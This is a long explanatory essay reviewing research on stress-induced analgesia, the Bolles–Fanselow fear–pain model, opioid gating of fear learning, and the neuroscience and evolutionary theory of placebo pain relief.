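*Opiate vs non-opiate footshock-induced analgesia (FSIA)* describes an apparent exception. Ninety seconds of shock to a rat's front paws produced pain relief that 0.1 mg/kg of naloxone weakened. The same shock to the hind paws produced relief that persisted even after 20 mg/kg, 200 times as much. The experimenters concluded that stress itself does not determine whether opioids are involved. Lewis's group repeated the experiment with different currents. Weak shock produced opioid relief and strong shock produced non-opioid relief, whichever paws received it. The most likely explanation is that a given current affects a rat more when applied to its hind paws.

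Severity alone doesn't explain which kind of pain relief a rat gets, because intermittent shock is as intense as continuous shock but still produces the opioid kind. Lewis suspects that the difference lies in what the rat learns. Steven Maier's group gave rats 80 inescapable tail-shocks. A day later, after a reminder shock, these rats showed opioid relief. Rats that had received the same amount of shock but could escape it showed either no relief or the non-opioid kind. Intermittent shock, unlike continuous shock, also made rats worse at a later escape task, a deficit called learned helplessness. So rats that have learned they can't stop the shock seem to get a different kind of relief than rats that are still trying. Similarly, different columns of the PAG respond to escapable and inescapable pain.

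Richard Bodnar's laboratory at Queens College sorted stressors into four types, according to whether the pain relief they produce depends on opioids and whether it depends on hormones. *Stress-Induced Analgesia*, also from Queens College, adds that when one of these systems relieves pain, it makes another less active, so their effects don't simply add up.

Much of the mechanism behind stress-induced analgesia works without the forebrain. Continuous shock stopped producing pain relief when experimenters cut the spinal cord, but still produced it when they disconnected the forebrain. It also relieved pain as much in rats under a barbiturate anaesthetic as in waking rats. Unconscious rats can't choose to feel less pain, so at least some of this relief doesn't require anything like a decision.

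### Relief from a threat that does not hurt

The shock in these experiments was both painful and threatening, so either property might have triggered the pain relief. A threat that causes no pain is a better test. In 1978, Chance and colleagues showed that learned fear alone could make rats less sensitive to pain.

Some threats reduce rats' sensitivity to pain without any training. *Odors released by stressed rats produce opioid analgesia in unstressed rats* reports that unstressed rats became less sensitive to pain in a chamber that smelled of a recently shocked rat. Unfamiliar smells and the smell of unstressed rats had no effect, so novelty was not the cause. Naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors as naloxone does, reversed the analgesia.

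The expectation of pain has a similar effect in people. Willer, Dehen and Cambier (1981), in *Stress-induced analgesia in humans*, repeatedly made volunteers anticipate a painful shock to the foot. With each repetition, it took a stronger stimulus to trigger a protective reflex in the leg. Naloxone reversed the change. Because the experimenters measured a reflex, the result shows that anticipation reduced a response to nociception, not just the volunteers' willingness to report pain.

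### Bolles and Fanselow's model

By 1980 researchers understood why pain was useful, but had only begun to ask why a system that removes it would be useful too. The psychologists Robert Bolles and Michael Fanselow gave the first full answer in *A perceptual-defensive-recuperative model of fear and pain* (1980). They argued that fear and pain are separate motivations with opposite functions, whereas earlier theorists had treated fear as a learned form of pain. Fear protects an animal from danger, mainly predators, by making it freeze or flee. Pain helps it recover from injury by making it rest and look after the wound.

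The two jobs conflict when a wounded animal is still in danger, and in the model the animal deals with them in order. In the perceptual phase, a rat notices something it has learned to associate with injury, such as a place where it was once attacked, and expects to be hurt again. In the defensive phase, this expectation produces fear, which makes the rat freeze or flee and triggers the release of opioids that reduce any pain it has. In the recuperative phase, the threat has passed and fear fades. The pain returns, and the rat rests and licks its wound.

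Pain relief is therefore a defensive behaviour in this model, like freezing. Fear and pain could each inhibit the other, but Bolles and Fanselow thought that fear had priority, because an animal has to survive before it can tend its wounds. They also held that an injury itself causes pain, while expecting one causes fear, so a wounded animal would get relief only if it also had reason to expect more harm.

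Fanselow and Baackes tested the model in 1982. They injected dilute formalin, an irritant, into a rat's hind paw, which normally makes the rat lift and lick the paw. Rats stopped doing this when the experimenters presented a cue for shock. Zelikowsky and Fanselow report in *Conditional Analgesia, Negative Feedback, and Error Correction* that rats also given naltrexone, an opioid blocker, went back to tending the paw in the presence of the cue. In related experiments, opioid blockers left freezing unchanged, which suggests that the drug did not restore licking by making the rats less afraid. The natural reading is that fear had suppressed the pain that made the rats lick, not that freezing had simply kept them from licking.

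Rats also normally prefer a shock with a warning to one without, and naloxone removes this preference. Rats may therefore value the warning partly because it triggers pain relief before the shock arrives. A rat that could switch on this relief by itself would presumably care less about being warned.

### The commentaries

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the model with responses from other researchers, 21 of which are listed on PhilArchive. Howard Fields, who later described the ON-cells and OFF-cells, raised a serious objection in the title of his response, "Pain is sufficient to activate the endorphin-mediated analgesia system". If Fields was right, an injured animal would get pain relief whether or not it was afraid.

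The experiments on anaesthetised rats support Fields, because shock produced pain relief in those rats even though they could hardly have been afraid. But Maier's results count against a purely pain-driven account, since the same amount of shock had different effects depending on whether rats could escape it. The smell of a frightened rat also made rats that had not been hurt less sensitive to pain. Fear and pain can probably each trigger relief, so fear is important but not necessary.

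Hayes's title emphasised "the multiplicity of physiological and behavioral variables" that affect responses to pain. Gary Greenberg's title was a blunter complaint, "Premature theorizing is not always parsimonious". Hayes's caution was justified on the chemistry. Bolles and Fanselow attributed the relief to endorphins, but Lewis's group showed in the same year that some stress-induced relief does not depend on opioids. The functional argument still holds, because an animal that needs to run benefits from relief whatever chemical produces it.

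Bolles and Fanselow titled their reply "PDR – a multi-level model of fear and pain". According to PhilArchive, the exchange resumed in 1982, when Holger Ursin wrote "Pain is pain and fear is fear" and the two replied with "Independence and competition in aversive motivation". Fanselow still held that position in 2018, when he argued in *Emotion, motivation and function* that it is illogical to treat fear and pain as parts of one emotion when they produce different behaviour and fear powerfully suppresses pain. This is a good reason to think that fear and pain compete, but Fields could accept that and still hold that pain can bring relief without fear.

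### How near the danger is

In 1988 Fanselow and Lester refined the model by proposing that how an animal defends itself depends on how likely it thinks it is to be eaten. Fanselow Lab's *Predatory Imminence Continuum* describes three modes of defence, ordered by this perceived risk.

A rat that lives near cats but has not met one today is in the pre-encounter mode. It eats fewer, larger meals, which reduces its chances of meeting a cat. Once it detects a cat, it enters the post-encounter mode and freezes, so that the cat is less likely to notice or attack it. If the cat strikes, the rat enters what Fanselow and Lester called the circa-strike mode, screaming and struggling violently to escape. Fanselow matches these modes to anxiety, fear and panic.

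Nearness on this scale is psychological as well as physical. It depends on how soon contact may come, how likely it is, and what kind of predator is involved. A gazelle, for example, flees from a lion sooner than from a hyena. Experimenters can move a rat from one mode to another by changing the probability of shock. Learning also affects nearness, because a single shock is enough to make a rat treat a harmless cage as a place where a predator is close.

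Pain relief belongs mainly to the later modes. A learned cue for shock produces both relief and freezing, and Zelikowsky and Fanselow link the relief to defence at the moment of attack. This is probably because relief does about the same harm however close the predator is, but becomes more useful as the predator approaches. With no cat in sight, a rat gains nothing by ignoring a sore paw and may make the injury worse, but once it is in a cat's jaws, it may die if it stops to protect the paw. Fanselow points out that an animal can miss one chance to mate and try again, but will leave no more offspring if it fails to defend itself once.

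The imminence of danger might also explain why stronger shock produces a different kind of pain relief, since the PAG's freezing column relies on opioids and its fight-or-flight column does not. If a weak or brief shock puts a rat in freezing mode and a strong one puts it in struggling mode, the relief should change from opioid to non-opioid, as Terman and colleagues found. But those experiments varied the current and not the rat's estimate of danger, so they don't test the idea directly.

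### When stress makes pain worse

Mild stress, such as a puff of air, can increase pain through the ON-cells instead of relieving it. In this state, called stress-induced hyperalgesia, even harmless stimuli may hurt. Chen and Heinricher report that stress can either relieve or increase pain in people, including outside the laboratory after severe trauma.

The 1980 model does not obviously explain this result, since in it fear only suppresses pain. The later idea of imminence explains it better. *Neural circuitry underlying pain* distinguishes certainty that something painful is about to happen, which goes with fear and reduced sensitivity, from uncertainty about what is coming, which goes with anxiety. Chen and Heinricher report that anxiety can increase pain, and Fanselow places anxiety at the least imminent end of the scale, before the predator appears. An animal at that stage still has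 time to protect a wound, and greater sensitivity could help it notice harm early, though the same sensitivity would hinder it once a predator was close.

This explanation came after the results, and a puff of air only poorly imitates a distant predator. The explanation would be more convincing if someone took one group of animals through all the stages of an approaching threat and found that their sensitivity rose and then fell. The processes that raise and lower sensitivity may also run at the same time. In Willer and colleagues' experiment, naloxone lowered the volunteers' reflex threshold below its starting level. Perhaps waiting for the shock had also made them more sensitive, and their own opioids had been hiding it.

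### Relief as a correction to learning

Fanselow also proposed that a rat's nervous system uses conditional analgesia, the pain relief triggered by a learned cue, to compute prediction error. If a cue for shock relieves pain, the shock that follows hurts less, and the animal should learn less from it. The better the animal has learned the cue, the greater the relief and the less it should learn from the shock.

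The Rescorla–Wagner model quantifies this. Suppose the shock (λ) has a strength of 100 and the learning rate (α × β) is 0.3. At the first shock the rat expects nothing, so it feels the full 100 and its fear of the cue rises to 30. At the second, the cue triggers 30 units of relief, so the shock's effective strength is 70 and fear rises by 21 to 51. The third shock has an effective strength of 49 and raises fear to 65.7, so a fourth would have an effective strength of 34.3. If a drug blocks the relief completely, every shock has an effective strength of 100 and adds another 30 to the rat's fear.

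| Shock | Effective strength | Fear afterwards | Fear afterwards with relief blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 70 | 51 | 60 |
| 3 | 49 | 65.7 | 90 |
| 4 | 34.3 | 76.0 | 120 |

These figures imply that an opioid blocker should increase fear learning over several shocks but not after a single shock, because no learned relief exists yet. A drug that only made shocks more painful, by 30% for instance, would raise fear after the first shock from 30 to 39. McNally (2009), in *The Roles of Endogenous Opioids in Fear Learning*, reports that naloxone usually increases fear learning but does not when there is only one shock. That result also weakens Fields's objection here, because although a shock may trigger relief by itself, the relief apparently comes too late to reduce fear learning from that same shock.

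The same arithmetic explains blocking, the failure to learn about a new cue that appears with a familiar one. If fear of a tone has reached 100, the tone triggers enough relief to cancel the pain of the shock, so the rat learns nothing about a light that appears with the tone. If the relief is prevented, fear of the light should rise by 30 units on the first trial.

Fanselow and Bolles tested a version of this in 1979. They gave one group of rats 15 pairings in which a tone came before a shock, and another group 15 pairings in the reverse order, which teaches much less fear of the tone. Both groups then received one tone and one shock in a new place. Without naloxone, the rats that already feared the tone came to fear the new place less than the other group did. Naloxone removed this difference but did not change how much the rats feared the tone.

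McNally and Cole found stronger evidence in 2006 by comparing cues within the same rats. They trained rats to fear cue A, then paired shock with A and B together, and with two new cues, C and D, together. Without naloxone, rats learned to fear D more than B. Naloxone raised their fear of B to the level of D but did not change their fear of D. If it had made the shocks hurt more, or strengthened memory in general, it should have affected both. Blocking one type of opioid receptor in the lower part of the PAG had the same effect as naloxone, without changing how much the rats froze during training.

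Opioids also help animals lose fear. When a cue appears without the shock, it still triggers pain relief, but there is no pain to relieve. Zelikowsky and Fanselow suggest that activity in the pain pathway then falls below its resting level, and that the animal learns from this drop to fear the cue less. This is physiologically plausible, since morphine reduces the spontaneous firing of neurons in the dorsal horn. McNally and Westbrook tested the prediction in rats that had learned to fear a sound, playing it six times, for two minutes each, without shock. Rats given naloxone beforehand lost less fear. The same dose had no effect when given after the session or just before the final test, so the drug interfered with learning rather than with memory or the expression of fear.

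The account has gaps. Animals are slow to learn about a cue they have often met with no consequence, and naloxone doesn't change this. A loud tone also reduces learning about a faint light when the two come before a single shock, although neither cue has had a chance to become a trigger for pain relief. Attention probably explains these cases better than opioids do.

### Where the correction happens

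Zelikowsky and Fanselow place the subtraction where pain signals enter the nervous system, most likely in the dorsal horn. McNally accepts that opioids carry the expectation but doubts that pain relief in the spinal cord is the whole mechanism. Learned pain relief often doesn't depend on opioids. Opioid blockers speed up fear learning even when the unpleasant event is a loud noise, which sends no pain signal up the spinal cord, and they impair the loss of fear when there is no unpleasant event. Rats that have learned to expect a shock also still detect and respond to it.

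McNally proposes that the PAG also controls signals on their way up, through the thalamus to the amygdala and the frontal cortex. In rats, neurons in the amygdala respond strongly to the first shocks and less as the animal learns to expect them. When Johansen and colleagues temporarily inactivated the PAG, this decline did not occur. In people, Eippert and colleagues paired a cue with painful heat and found that naloxone increased fear learning. Part of the anterior cingulate cortex normally responded less to the heat as training went on, and naloxone weakened this decline.

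If McNally is right, the brain can reduce how much an animal learns from a shock while leaving much of the sensation in place, which is nearly the opposite of what a fleeing animal needs.

### Accurate fear

Gating makes learning more accurate on either account of where the correction happens. In the example, the fear of a rat without learned relief would rise past the correct level on the fourth shock and keep rising. The rat would also come to fear anything else that was present, such as a light that predicted only what the tone already did. It would then avoid many safe places and miss the food there. Gating removes only the part of the signal that the animal already expected. If the shock doubled to 200 when the rat's fear was at 65.7, an effective shock of 134.3 would remain.

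The rat also can't easily abuse this kind of relief, because a cue relieves pain only to the extent that real shocks have taught the rat to fear that cue. If the cue stops predicting shock, the relief fades along with the fear.

However, the correction slows learning when a familiar danger gets worse. Young and Fanselow paired a tone with a weak shock once a day for ten days and then switched to a strong shock. The rats learned slowly about the strong shock, but naloxone removed the delay. For example, if the weak shock had taught 40 units of fear, the first strong shock of 100 would add only 18 units instead of the 30 it would add without the correction.

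Analgesia set off by innate triggers is harder to explain. A rat that smells a frightened companion becomes less sensitive to pain before it has learned anything about the place it is in. If it is then injured there, the analgesia may help it escape, but may also weaken what it learns from the injury and leave it less afraid of the place than it should be.

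## Placebo pain relief, from the naloxone experiment of 1978 to brainstem imaging

A rat in danger gets pain relief because something outside it, such as a shock or a smell, triggers the relief. Placebo analgesia looks more like something a brain could bring about on its own, because the relief comes from expectation or earlier conditioning and not from a drug's own action. A patient who hurts less after an injection of salt water has received nothing that acts on the wound or the nerves, and only what the patient's brain has learned or expects has changed.

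### The dental experiment

Levine, Gordon and Fields (1978), in *The mechanism of placebo analgesia*, tested whether the brain's own opioids produce placebo pain relief. Their patients had just had impacted lower wisdom teeth removed. Three hours after surgery, and again at four hours, each patient received either naloxone or a placebo at random, and neither the patients nor the staff knew which.

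Patients given naloxone reported more pain than patients given the placebo. Among those who received the placebo first, the experimenters classed patients as responders if their pain fell or stayed the same, and as nonresponders if it rose. Unchanged pain counted as a response because pain normally climbs steadily in the hours after this operation. The group confirmed this rise in *Role of pain in placebo analgesia* (1979), a study of 107 patients, by giving some placebos without the patients' knowledge. Naloxone given as the second dose increased pain in the responders but not in the nonresponders, and the two groups ended with the same average pain. This result would be expected if the responders had been releasing opioids and naloxone had cancelled the effect.

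Fields told The Last Word on Nothing that the team had never intended to study placebos (*The Really Big, Astounding Experiment That Changed Everything*). Unlike patients in earlier studies, those in this one might receive morphine, which seems to have led some to expect relief.

But the design left room for another explanation. Suppose a placebo lowers a patient's pain from 6 to 4, and naloxone raises anyone's pain by 2 for unrelated reasons. A patient given both would be back at 6, as if naloxone had blocked the placebo. Gracely, Dubner and Wolskee (1983), in *Placebo and naloxone can alter post-surgical pain by separate mechanisms*, tested this by giving surgical patients naloxone through hidden infusions, separately from the placebo. Placebos still relieved pain after naloxone had blocked the opioid receptors, and naloxone alone increased pain. Together, the two effects were large enough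 to explain the apparent reversal.

Naloxone did not worsen pain in the 1978 nonresponders, which counts against a simple version of this objection. But the experimenters had sorted patients by how their pain changed, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. To settle the question, researchers needed a kind of pain that naloxone does not itself affect.

### Expectation and conditioning

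Amanzio and Benedetti (1999), in *Neuropharmacological Dissection of Placebo Analgesia*, cut off the blood supply to each volunteer's arm with an inflated cuff, had the volunteer squeeze a hand exerciser 12 times, and timed how long the pain took to become unbearable. This was usually 13 or 14 minutes. In 56 untreated people the time did not change over four days, so any improvement after a placebo could not be natural recovery. The time also did not change in 25 people who unknowingly received naloxone through a line running behind a screen, which answers Gracely's objection that naloxone might worsen pain by itself, at least for this kind of pain.

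The rest of the 229 volunteers received an injection in full view. Some had no training and heard only that it was a powerful painkiller. Others had received a real painkiller on the previous two days, either morphine or ketorolac, an anti-inflammatory drug that does not act on opioid receptors. On the test day, the experimenters told some of these people that they were getting the same painkiller again, and the rest that the injection was an antibiotic.

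| Earlier training | What people believed they were getting | Effect of salt water | Effect of naloxone in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Painkiller | Relief | No relief |
| Morphine | Morphine | Relief | No relief |
| Morphine | Antibiotic | Smaller relief | No relief |
| Ketorolac | Ketorolac | Relief | Reduced relief |
| Ketorolac | Antibiotic | Relief | Relief unchanged |

Expecting relief therefore always activated the body's opioids, while training alone did so only if the training drug was an opioid. This would explain why earlier studies disagreed about naloxone, since their patients had different histories of taking painkillers. The effect of training also seems to have been quite specific to each person. Volunteers who got more relief from morphine on the third day got more from salt water on the fourth, with a correlation of 0.63 among those who expected morphine and 0.86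 among those who expected an antibiotic.

The rule is probably too simple. Each trained group had only 13 to 17 people, and most of the volunteers had taken painkillers before, so even the untrained group had probably had some training in ordinary life. In *Opioidergic activation of the descending pain inhibitory system underlies placebo analgesia*, Neyama, Wu and colleagues (2025) used gabapentin, a non-opioid drug, to train rats with nerve injuries, and still found that opioid-sensitive neurons in the frontal cortex took part in the placebo relief. In contrast, *Naltrexone during pain conditioning* reports that volunteers learned to feel more or less pain in response to cues even with their opioid receptors blocked, though its sample was small.

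All of these human results depend on people reporting their pain honestly. Someone who believes in an injection might hold out longer in the cuff, or choose a lower number on a scale, to be consistent or polite. The naloxone results are the best evidence against this explanation. Volunteers given naloxone believed the same things about their injection as those given salt water, so they had the same reasons to be polite, but they got no relief. Amanzio and Benedetti also point to evidence that a placebo can slow breathing in people who have previously received opioids, even though nobody has told them to expect this. Neither finding rules out biased reporting as an explanation for the relief that followed ketorolac training, which naloxone did not reduce.

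### From the frontal cortex to the spinal cord

Eippert, Bingel and colleagues (2009), in *Activation of the Opioidergic Descending Pain Control System Underlies Placebo Analgesia*, combined naloxone with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. They put two identical creams on the forearms of 48 men and described one as lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. During training, they applied heat that each man had rated at about 80 out of 100 to the control patch, but secretly used heat rated at about 40 on the "lidocaine" patch. The next day, they gave the men naloxone or salt water, then applied the same heat, rated at about 60, to both patches.

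Among the 40 men with usable data, those given salt water rated the heat 36% lower on the "lidocaine" patch than on the control patch, while those given naloxone rated it only 10% lower. The two groups rated the control patch almost identically, so naloxone had not simply made heat hurt more. Sweating, which is harder to fake than a rating, followed a similar pattern.

The remaining 10% appeared in the men's pain ratings but not in their sweating or brain scans. Eippert and colleagues suspect the men were trying to stay consistent with their earlier answers. If they are right, reporting bias made up a little over a quarter of the apparent relief in the salt-water group.

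The scans also showed how an expectation might reach the descending pathway. With the placebo, activity in the front of the anterior cingulate cortex rose and fell more closely with activity in the PAG, and naloxone abolished this change. Where the two were more closely linked, the RVM also responded more strongly. The frontal regions were active mainly in the first half of each 20-second burst of heat, while the PAG and RVM stayed active throughout. Eippert and colleagues tentatively suggest that the cortex starts the relief and the brainstem maintains it.

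Evidence that less nociceptive activity reached the brain was weaker. Averaged over all the regions that responded to pain, naloxone's effect on placebo relief appeared only in the second half of the heat, and was barely statistically significant in a test that looked for change in one direction. The evidence from the spinal cord is similarly weak. In *Direct Evidence for Spinal Cord Involvement in Placebo Analgesia*, Eippert, Finsterbusch and colleagues (2009) scanned the necks of 15 men who had taken part in a placebo experiment about seven months earlier, and discarded the data from two. The placebo cream lowered average pain ratings from 71.1 to 52.3, or 26%, and the dorsal horn responded less to the heat. The reduction in the dorsal horn response had a p-value of 0.046 in a one-directional test, which would be about 0.09 in a two-directional one. The men were not scanned during harmless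 touch, so the reduction may not be specific to nociception.

Part of the relief may arise late, when the brain evaluates a nociceptive signal that has already arrived, which would explain why ratings change a lot while these scans change little. Eippert's group accepts that frontal regions may act directly on other parts of the cortex as well as through the brainstem. Placebo relief would then come partly from weakening the signal in the spinal cord and partly from minding the pain less.

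Reductions of 26% and 36% are also larger than patients should expect from a sugar pill, since clinical trials that include an untreated group generally find much smaller average relief. This is a fair objection to broad claims about placebos, but it doesn't show that the laboratory effect isn't real. People in the cream experiments received good evidence over a long period that the cream worked, while patients in a trial usually know that they may be taking a dummy pill. Averages also hide large differences between people. *Stimulus-independent and stimulus-dependent neural networks underpin placebo analgesia responsiveness in humans* describes a similar cream experiment in which 23 of 47 people responded.

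### A circuit through the cerebellum

Brain scans can show which regions are active during pain relief, but experimenters cannot easily switch those regions off in people. Chen, Niehaus and colleagues (2024), in *Neural circuit basis of placebo pain relief*, therefore adapted the experiment for mice. Each mouse could move between two chambers that looked different. For three days, the first chamber's floor was a painful 48°C and the second's was a comfortable 30°C, so the mouse learned that crossing over brought relief. On the test day, both floors were 48°C.

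Trained mice still preferred the second chamber, and after crossing into it they took longer than untrained mice to lick their paws, rear or jump. The relief lasted about 45 seconds. Naloxone eliminated the relief when given on the test day but not during training. Outside the apparatus, trained mice were as sensitive to pain as other mice.

The experimenters traced the effect to neurons running from the front of the anterior cingulate cortex to the pontine nucleus, a relay in the brainstem that had no known role in pain. These neurons became more active as the mice learned and fired most as a trained mouse first crossed into the second chamber. They did not respond to painful stimuli, and their activity fell as the mouse found that the second chamber's floor was hot too. The pontine nucleus sends signals to the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement, where some of the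 main output cells showed a similar pattern.

Silencing the pathway with light reduced the relief, and activating it with light made untrained mice slower to pull their paws from a hot plate. These results are much stronger evidence that the pathway causes pain relief than a correlation in a brain scan would be. But silencing the pathway also made untrained mice more sensitive to heat and touch, so some of the lost relief may have come from a general increase in sensitivity.

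The role of opioids here is also unclear. Naloxone removed the relief, but drugs that activate opioid receptors also weakened it. Many neurons in the pontine nucleus have these receptors. Since opioids usually inhibit neurons, and silencing these neurons removes the relief, the opioids that contribute to it may be acting somewhere else.

One candidate is the periaqueductal gray (PAG). UC San Diego's *Neurobiologists Hack Brain Circuits Tied to Placebo Pain Relief* describes a separate mouse experiment in which Matthew Banghart's group detected opioid release in the ventrolateral PAG during placebo relief. The group then blocked opioids at that site alone, using a form of naloxone that becomes active only under light, and found that the relief depended on opioids there. The cerebellar circuit may therefore add to the older pathway rather than replace it.

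Lauren Atlas, a placebo researcher who did not take part in Chen's experiment, told The Transmitter (*Cerebellar circuit may convert expected pain relief into real thing*) that the mouse model covers only learned expectations. People can also form expectations from what they are told. The physiologist Theanne Griffith suggested that movement may be part of the explanation. One of Chen's controls makes this harder to dismiss, because trained mice confined to a single chamber reacted equally fast in either one. The relief seems to have required crossing into the right chamber, not just being there. But the neurons' activity did not depend on how fast a mouse moved, and it did not rise when the mouse crossed back.

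### Relief on one patch of skin

A placebo that worked by improving mood or releasing a painkiller into the blood should reduce pain throughout the body. Lewis Crawford, Luke Henderson and colleagues tested this in *Somatotopic organization of brainstem analgesic circuitry* (2025), using a 7-tesla scanner, which is strong enough to show separate parts of the PAG and RVM. They trained 93 people by applying fake lidocaine and secretly reducing the heat, much as Eippert's group had done. Some people were tested at more than one body site, giving 45 tests on the face, 46 on the arm and 41 on the leg.

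Pain relief was limited to the part of the body where the training had taken place. *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia* reports that the experimenters also tested the forearms of 23 people during the face experiment and found no significant reduction in pain there, even in people whose faces had clearly become less sensitive. An earlier experiment found the same thing on a smaller scale. Experimenters put different creams on different fingers, and the finger with the most promising cream got the most relief.

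The location of the brainstem activity also depended on the body region. Pain relief in the face accompanied changes towards the front of the lateral PAG, and relief in the arm or leg accompanied changes further back. The RVM had a similar order, from face to arm to leg. Henderson's group had predicted this because, in animals, the front of the lateral PAG coordinates confrontation, in which the face is most exposed, and the back coordinates running. An animal that could numb only the part at risk would keep its full sensitivity elsewhere.

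This is fairly good evidence that placebo relief uses a circuit built for defence. The orderly map in the brainstem is hard to explain by a wish to please, even though that wish could lead a person to report less pain only where the cream was. The scans are open to interpretation, though, because relief went with a fall in the signal in the lateral PAG, whereas Eippert's group had seen a rise in the PAG. Henderson and colleagues explain that the signal reflects activity at local connections more than the firing of output neurons, so a fall could mean that inhibitory cells had become less active, allowing the output neurons to fire. That is plausible, but it allows either a rise or a fall to count as evidence that the PAG is producing relief.

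The location also makes it unclear which chemicals produce the relief. In animals, relief from the lateral PAG does not depend on opioids, but naloxone removed most of the relief in Eippert's cream experiment. Crawford suggests in the University of Sydney's *Placebo pain relief works differently across human body, study finds* (2025) that the body's own cannabinoids may produce localised relief. Repeating the 7-tesla experiment with naloxone, and then with a drug that blocks cannabinoid receptors, would test this directly.

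Training Banghart's mice with one kind of pain also protected them against other kinds, including pain from an injury that came after the training. Chen's mice likewise reacted less to an irritant injection while in the apparatus. These results seem to contradict the idea of local relief, but relief that covers several kinds of pain may still be limited to one place on the body. The cue may also affect where relief is expected, since a cream on the cheek is a reason to expect it there and a chamber that has always been safe is a reason to expect it all over.

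### Expectation as evidence

One influential account treats pain as the brain's best estimate, made by combining incoming signals with what it already expects. It is called Bayesian after the rule in probability theory for updating a belief in the light of new evidence. The brain gives each source a weight according to its reliability, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation, a measure of uncertainty:

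pain = (wₑ × expected pain + wₛ × incoming signal) / (wₑ + wₛ)

Suppose a person expects pain of 30 because of a cream, and the heat sends a signal worth 70. If the expectation and the signal are equally reliable, they get equal weight and the person feels 50. Doubling the standard deviation of the expectation cuts its weight to a quarter. The signal then counts four times as much as the expectation, and the person feels (30 + 4 × 70) / 5 = 62. The expectation now reduces pain by 8 points instead of 20.

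The rule also covers nocebo effects, in which expecting more pain makes pain worse. If the person expects 90 instead of 30, the same signal of 70 feels like 80 when the expectation and the signal are equally reliable, and like 74 when the expectation is twice as uncertain as the signal. Experiments support the idea that a credible warning can make pain worse. Atlas describes studies in which researchers trained people for several days to expect relief from a treatment and then told them that a new drug would increase their pain, and the warning had a stronger effect than the training.

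According to the abstract reproduced in Bownds's *Nocebo pain facilitation occurs at spinal cord level* (2013), Stephan Geuter and Christian Büchel found that a nocebo treatment increased the spinal cord's response to pain, in the same place that responded to pain itself. So expectation seems able to raise or lower pain signals at their first relay. Almeida and Tavares cite 7-tesla scans in which placebo and nocebo effects involved separable brainstem circuits. The brain may therefore follow the same rule using different circuits.

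Büchel, Geuter and colleagues (2014), in *Placebo analgesia*, relate the calculation to anatomy by treating the pathways up to the brain and back down as a loop. In this kind of scheme, called predictive coding, higher regions send predictions down and lower regions send back whatever the predictions did not account for. Recent scans also provide some evidence for the weights, since they suggest that PAG activity varies with how precise an expectation is as well as how much relief is expected.

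The account's weakness is its flexibility. If a placebo produces little relief, a defender can always say the expectation was uncertain, so experimenters must measure that uncertainty separately for the result to count for or against the theory. The account also cannot explain the relief that Amanzio and Benedetti found in people who thought they were getting an antibiotic, unless "expectation" includes things the brain has learned but the person doesn't believe.

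Still, the calculation makes placebo relief look less like self-deception. In the cream experiments, heat on the treated patch had been milder during training, so the brain had good evidence for expecting less pain. It went wrong only because the experimenters changed the temperature without saying so. The expectation should then correct itself, but slowly. Suppose each trial closes half the gap between expected and felt pain. If the person felt the raw signal of 70, one trial would raise the expectation from 30 to 50. But the person feels only 50, so the expectation rises to 40. Because the relief reduces the pain that would correct the expectation, it continues for a while after the temperature changes before it fades.

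### Placebos without deception

The calculation also suggests why people can't just decide to hurt less. If someone facing the same signal of 70 tells himself, without any reason, that the heat will not hurt at all, his expectation of 0 might be five times as uncertain as the signal. It then gets 1/25 of the signal's weight, and he feels 67. A doctor's modest promise will relieve his pain more than his own extravagant one, because he believes the doctor's more.

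Open-label placebos can relieve pain even though people know that they contain no drug. This suggests that relief doesn't depend on having a credible reason to expect it. IASP describes an experiment in which a hidden injection of naloxone blocked the relief from an open-label placebo. If naloxone did not increase the pain by itself, as Gracely's group objected that it might have in the dental experiment, then people can release their own opioids without being deceived.

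Fabrizio Benedetti suggests that the ritual of receiving a drug may be enough to relieve pain. He compares it to a horror film, which produces bodily reactions even in people who know it is fiction. *The Signaling Theory of Symptoms* (Steinkopf, 2015) makes a similar evolutionary proposal, that symptoms ease once help has arrived. Benedetti's explanation also fits the volunteers who got relief from a supposed antibiotic, since they too had already had a needle, a drip and two days of a real painkiller, either morphine or ketorolac.

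The claim that relief needs a credible reason is therefore too strong. Relief doesn't require a false belief about a drug, and perhaps doesn't require a conscious belief at all. A person who knows that a pill is inert may still have heard that placebos work, or may have taken hundreds of pills that worked. In either case, the relief depends on an earlier experience, which the person can't produce by wishing.

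Placebos give people some access to their own pain relief, because anyone can buy sugar pills and take them. Amanzio and Benedetti's volunteers could presumably have trained themselves with real morphine and then had a friend substitute salt water. But learned relief probably has to be renewed with real relief from time to time. Chen's mice trained for three days with a floor that really was cooler, but when that floor was hot, they were licking their paws again in under a minute.

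## Evolutionary explanations of why relief waits for a cue, 2000 to the present

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thought placebo relief should puzzle evolutionary biologists, because people who can relieve or heal themselves so often wait for a pill, a doctor or a shaman first. In *Great Expectations* (2000), a lecture to a psychology congress in Stockholm, he argued that waiting is often the better policy.

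The argument starts from three facts: being well is normally better than being ill, people can often cure themselves, and they sometimes do so only under someone else's influence. Something must therefore hold the cure back until that influence arrives. If this pattern is no accident, holding back must sometimes leave people better off, either because the symptoms are useful or because the cure has drawbacks. When a cue releases the cure, the balance of benefits and drawbacks must have changed, or seem to have changed. These steps follow fairly closely from the assumption that the pattern is no accident, and critics mostly attack that assumption.

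### What relief and healing cost

Pain, fever and vomiting are defences. Pain makes an injured animal rest, fever helps kill bacteria, and vomiting removes toxins. Switching off a defence takes little energy. A brain can relieve pain by sending nerve signals down the spinal cord or releasing a small amount of its own opioids, but the animal may then injure a damaged leg further by walking on it.

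Healing itself takes a lot of energy. Humphrey cites evidence that a young child's developing immune system uses as much energy as the brain, and that animals lose weight when experimenters stimulate their immune systems without giving them extra food. An immune response also uses up scarce nutrients and can damage the body's own tissues.

Humphrey compares the body's regulator to a hospital manager who keeps some beds and drugs in reserve. Someone who sprains an ankle should stop if they are chasing a gazelle, even if it gets away, but keep going if they are running from a lion. A person with a cold can safely mount a full immune response at home with family, but may do better to hold something back when travelling among unknown dangers. Humphrey and Skoyles later developed the idea under the name "health governor" in *The evolutionary psychology of healing* (2012).

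The regulator needs information about what will happen next. Humphrey suggests that some of its rules are common to everyone, such as responding to the season or to being among friends. Others depend on personal beliefs, which vary too much for genes to link each one to the right bodily response. He therefore proposes that beliefs act through hope and despair, which everyone shares.

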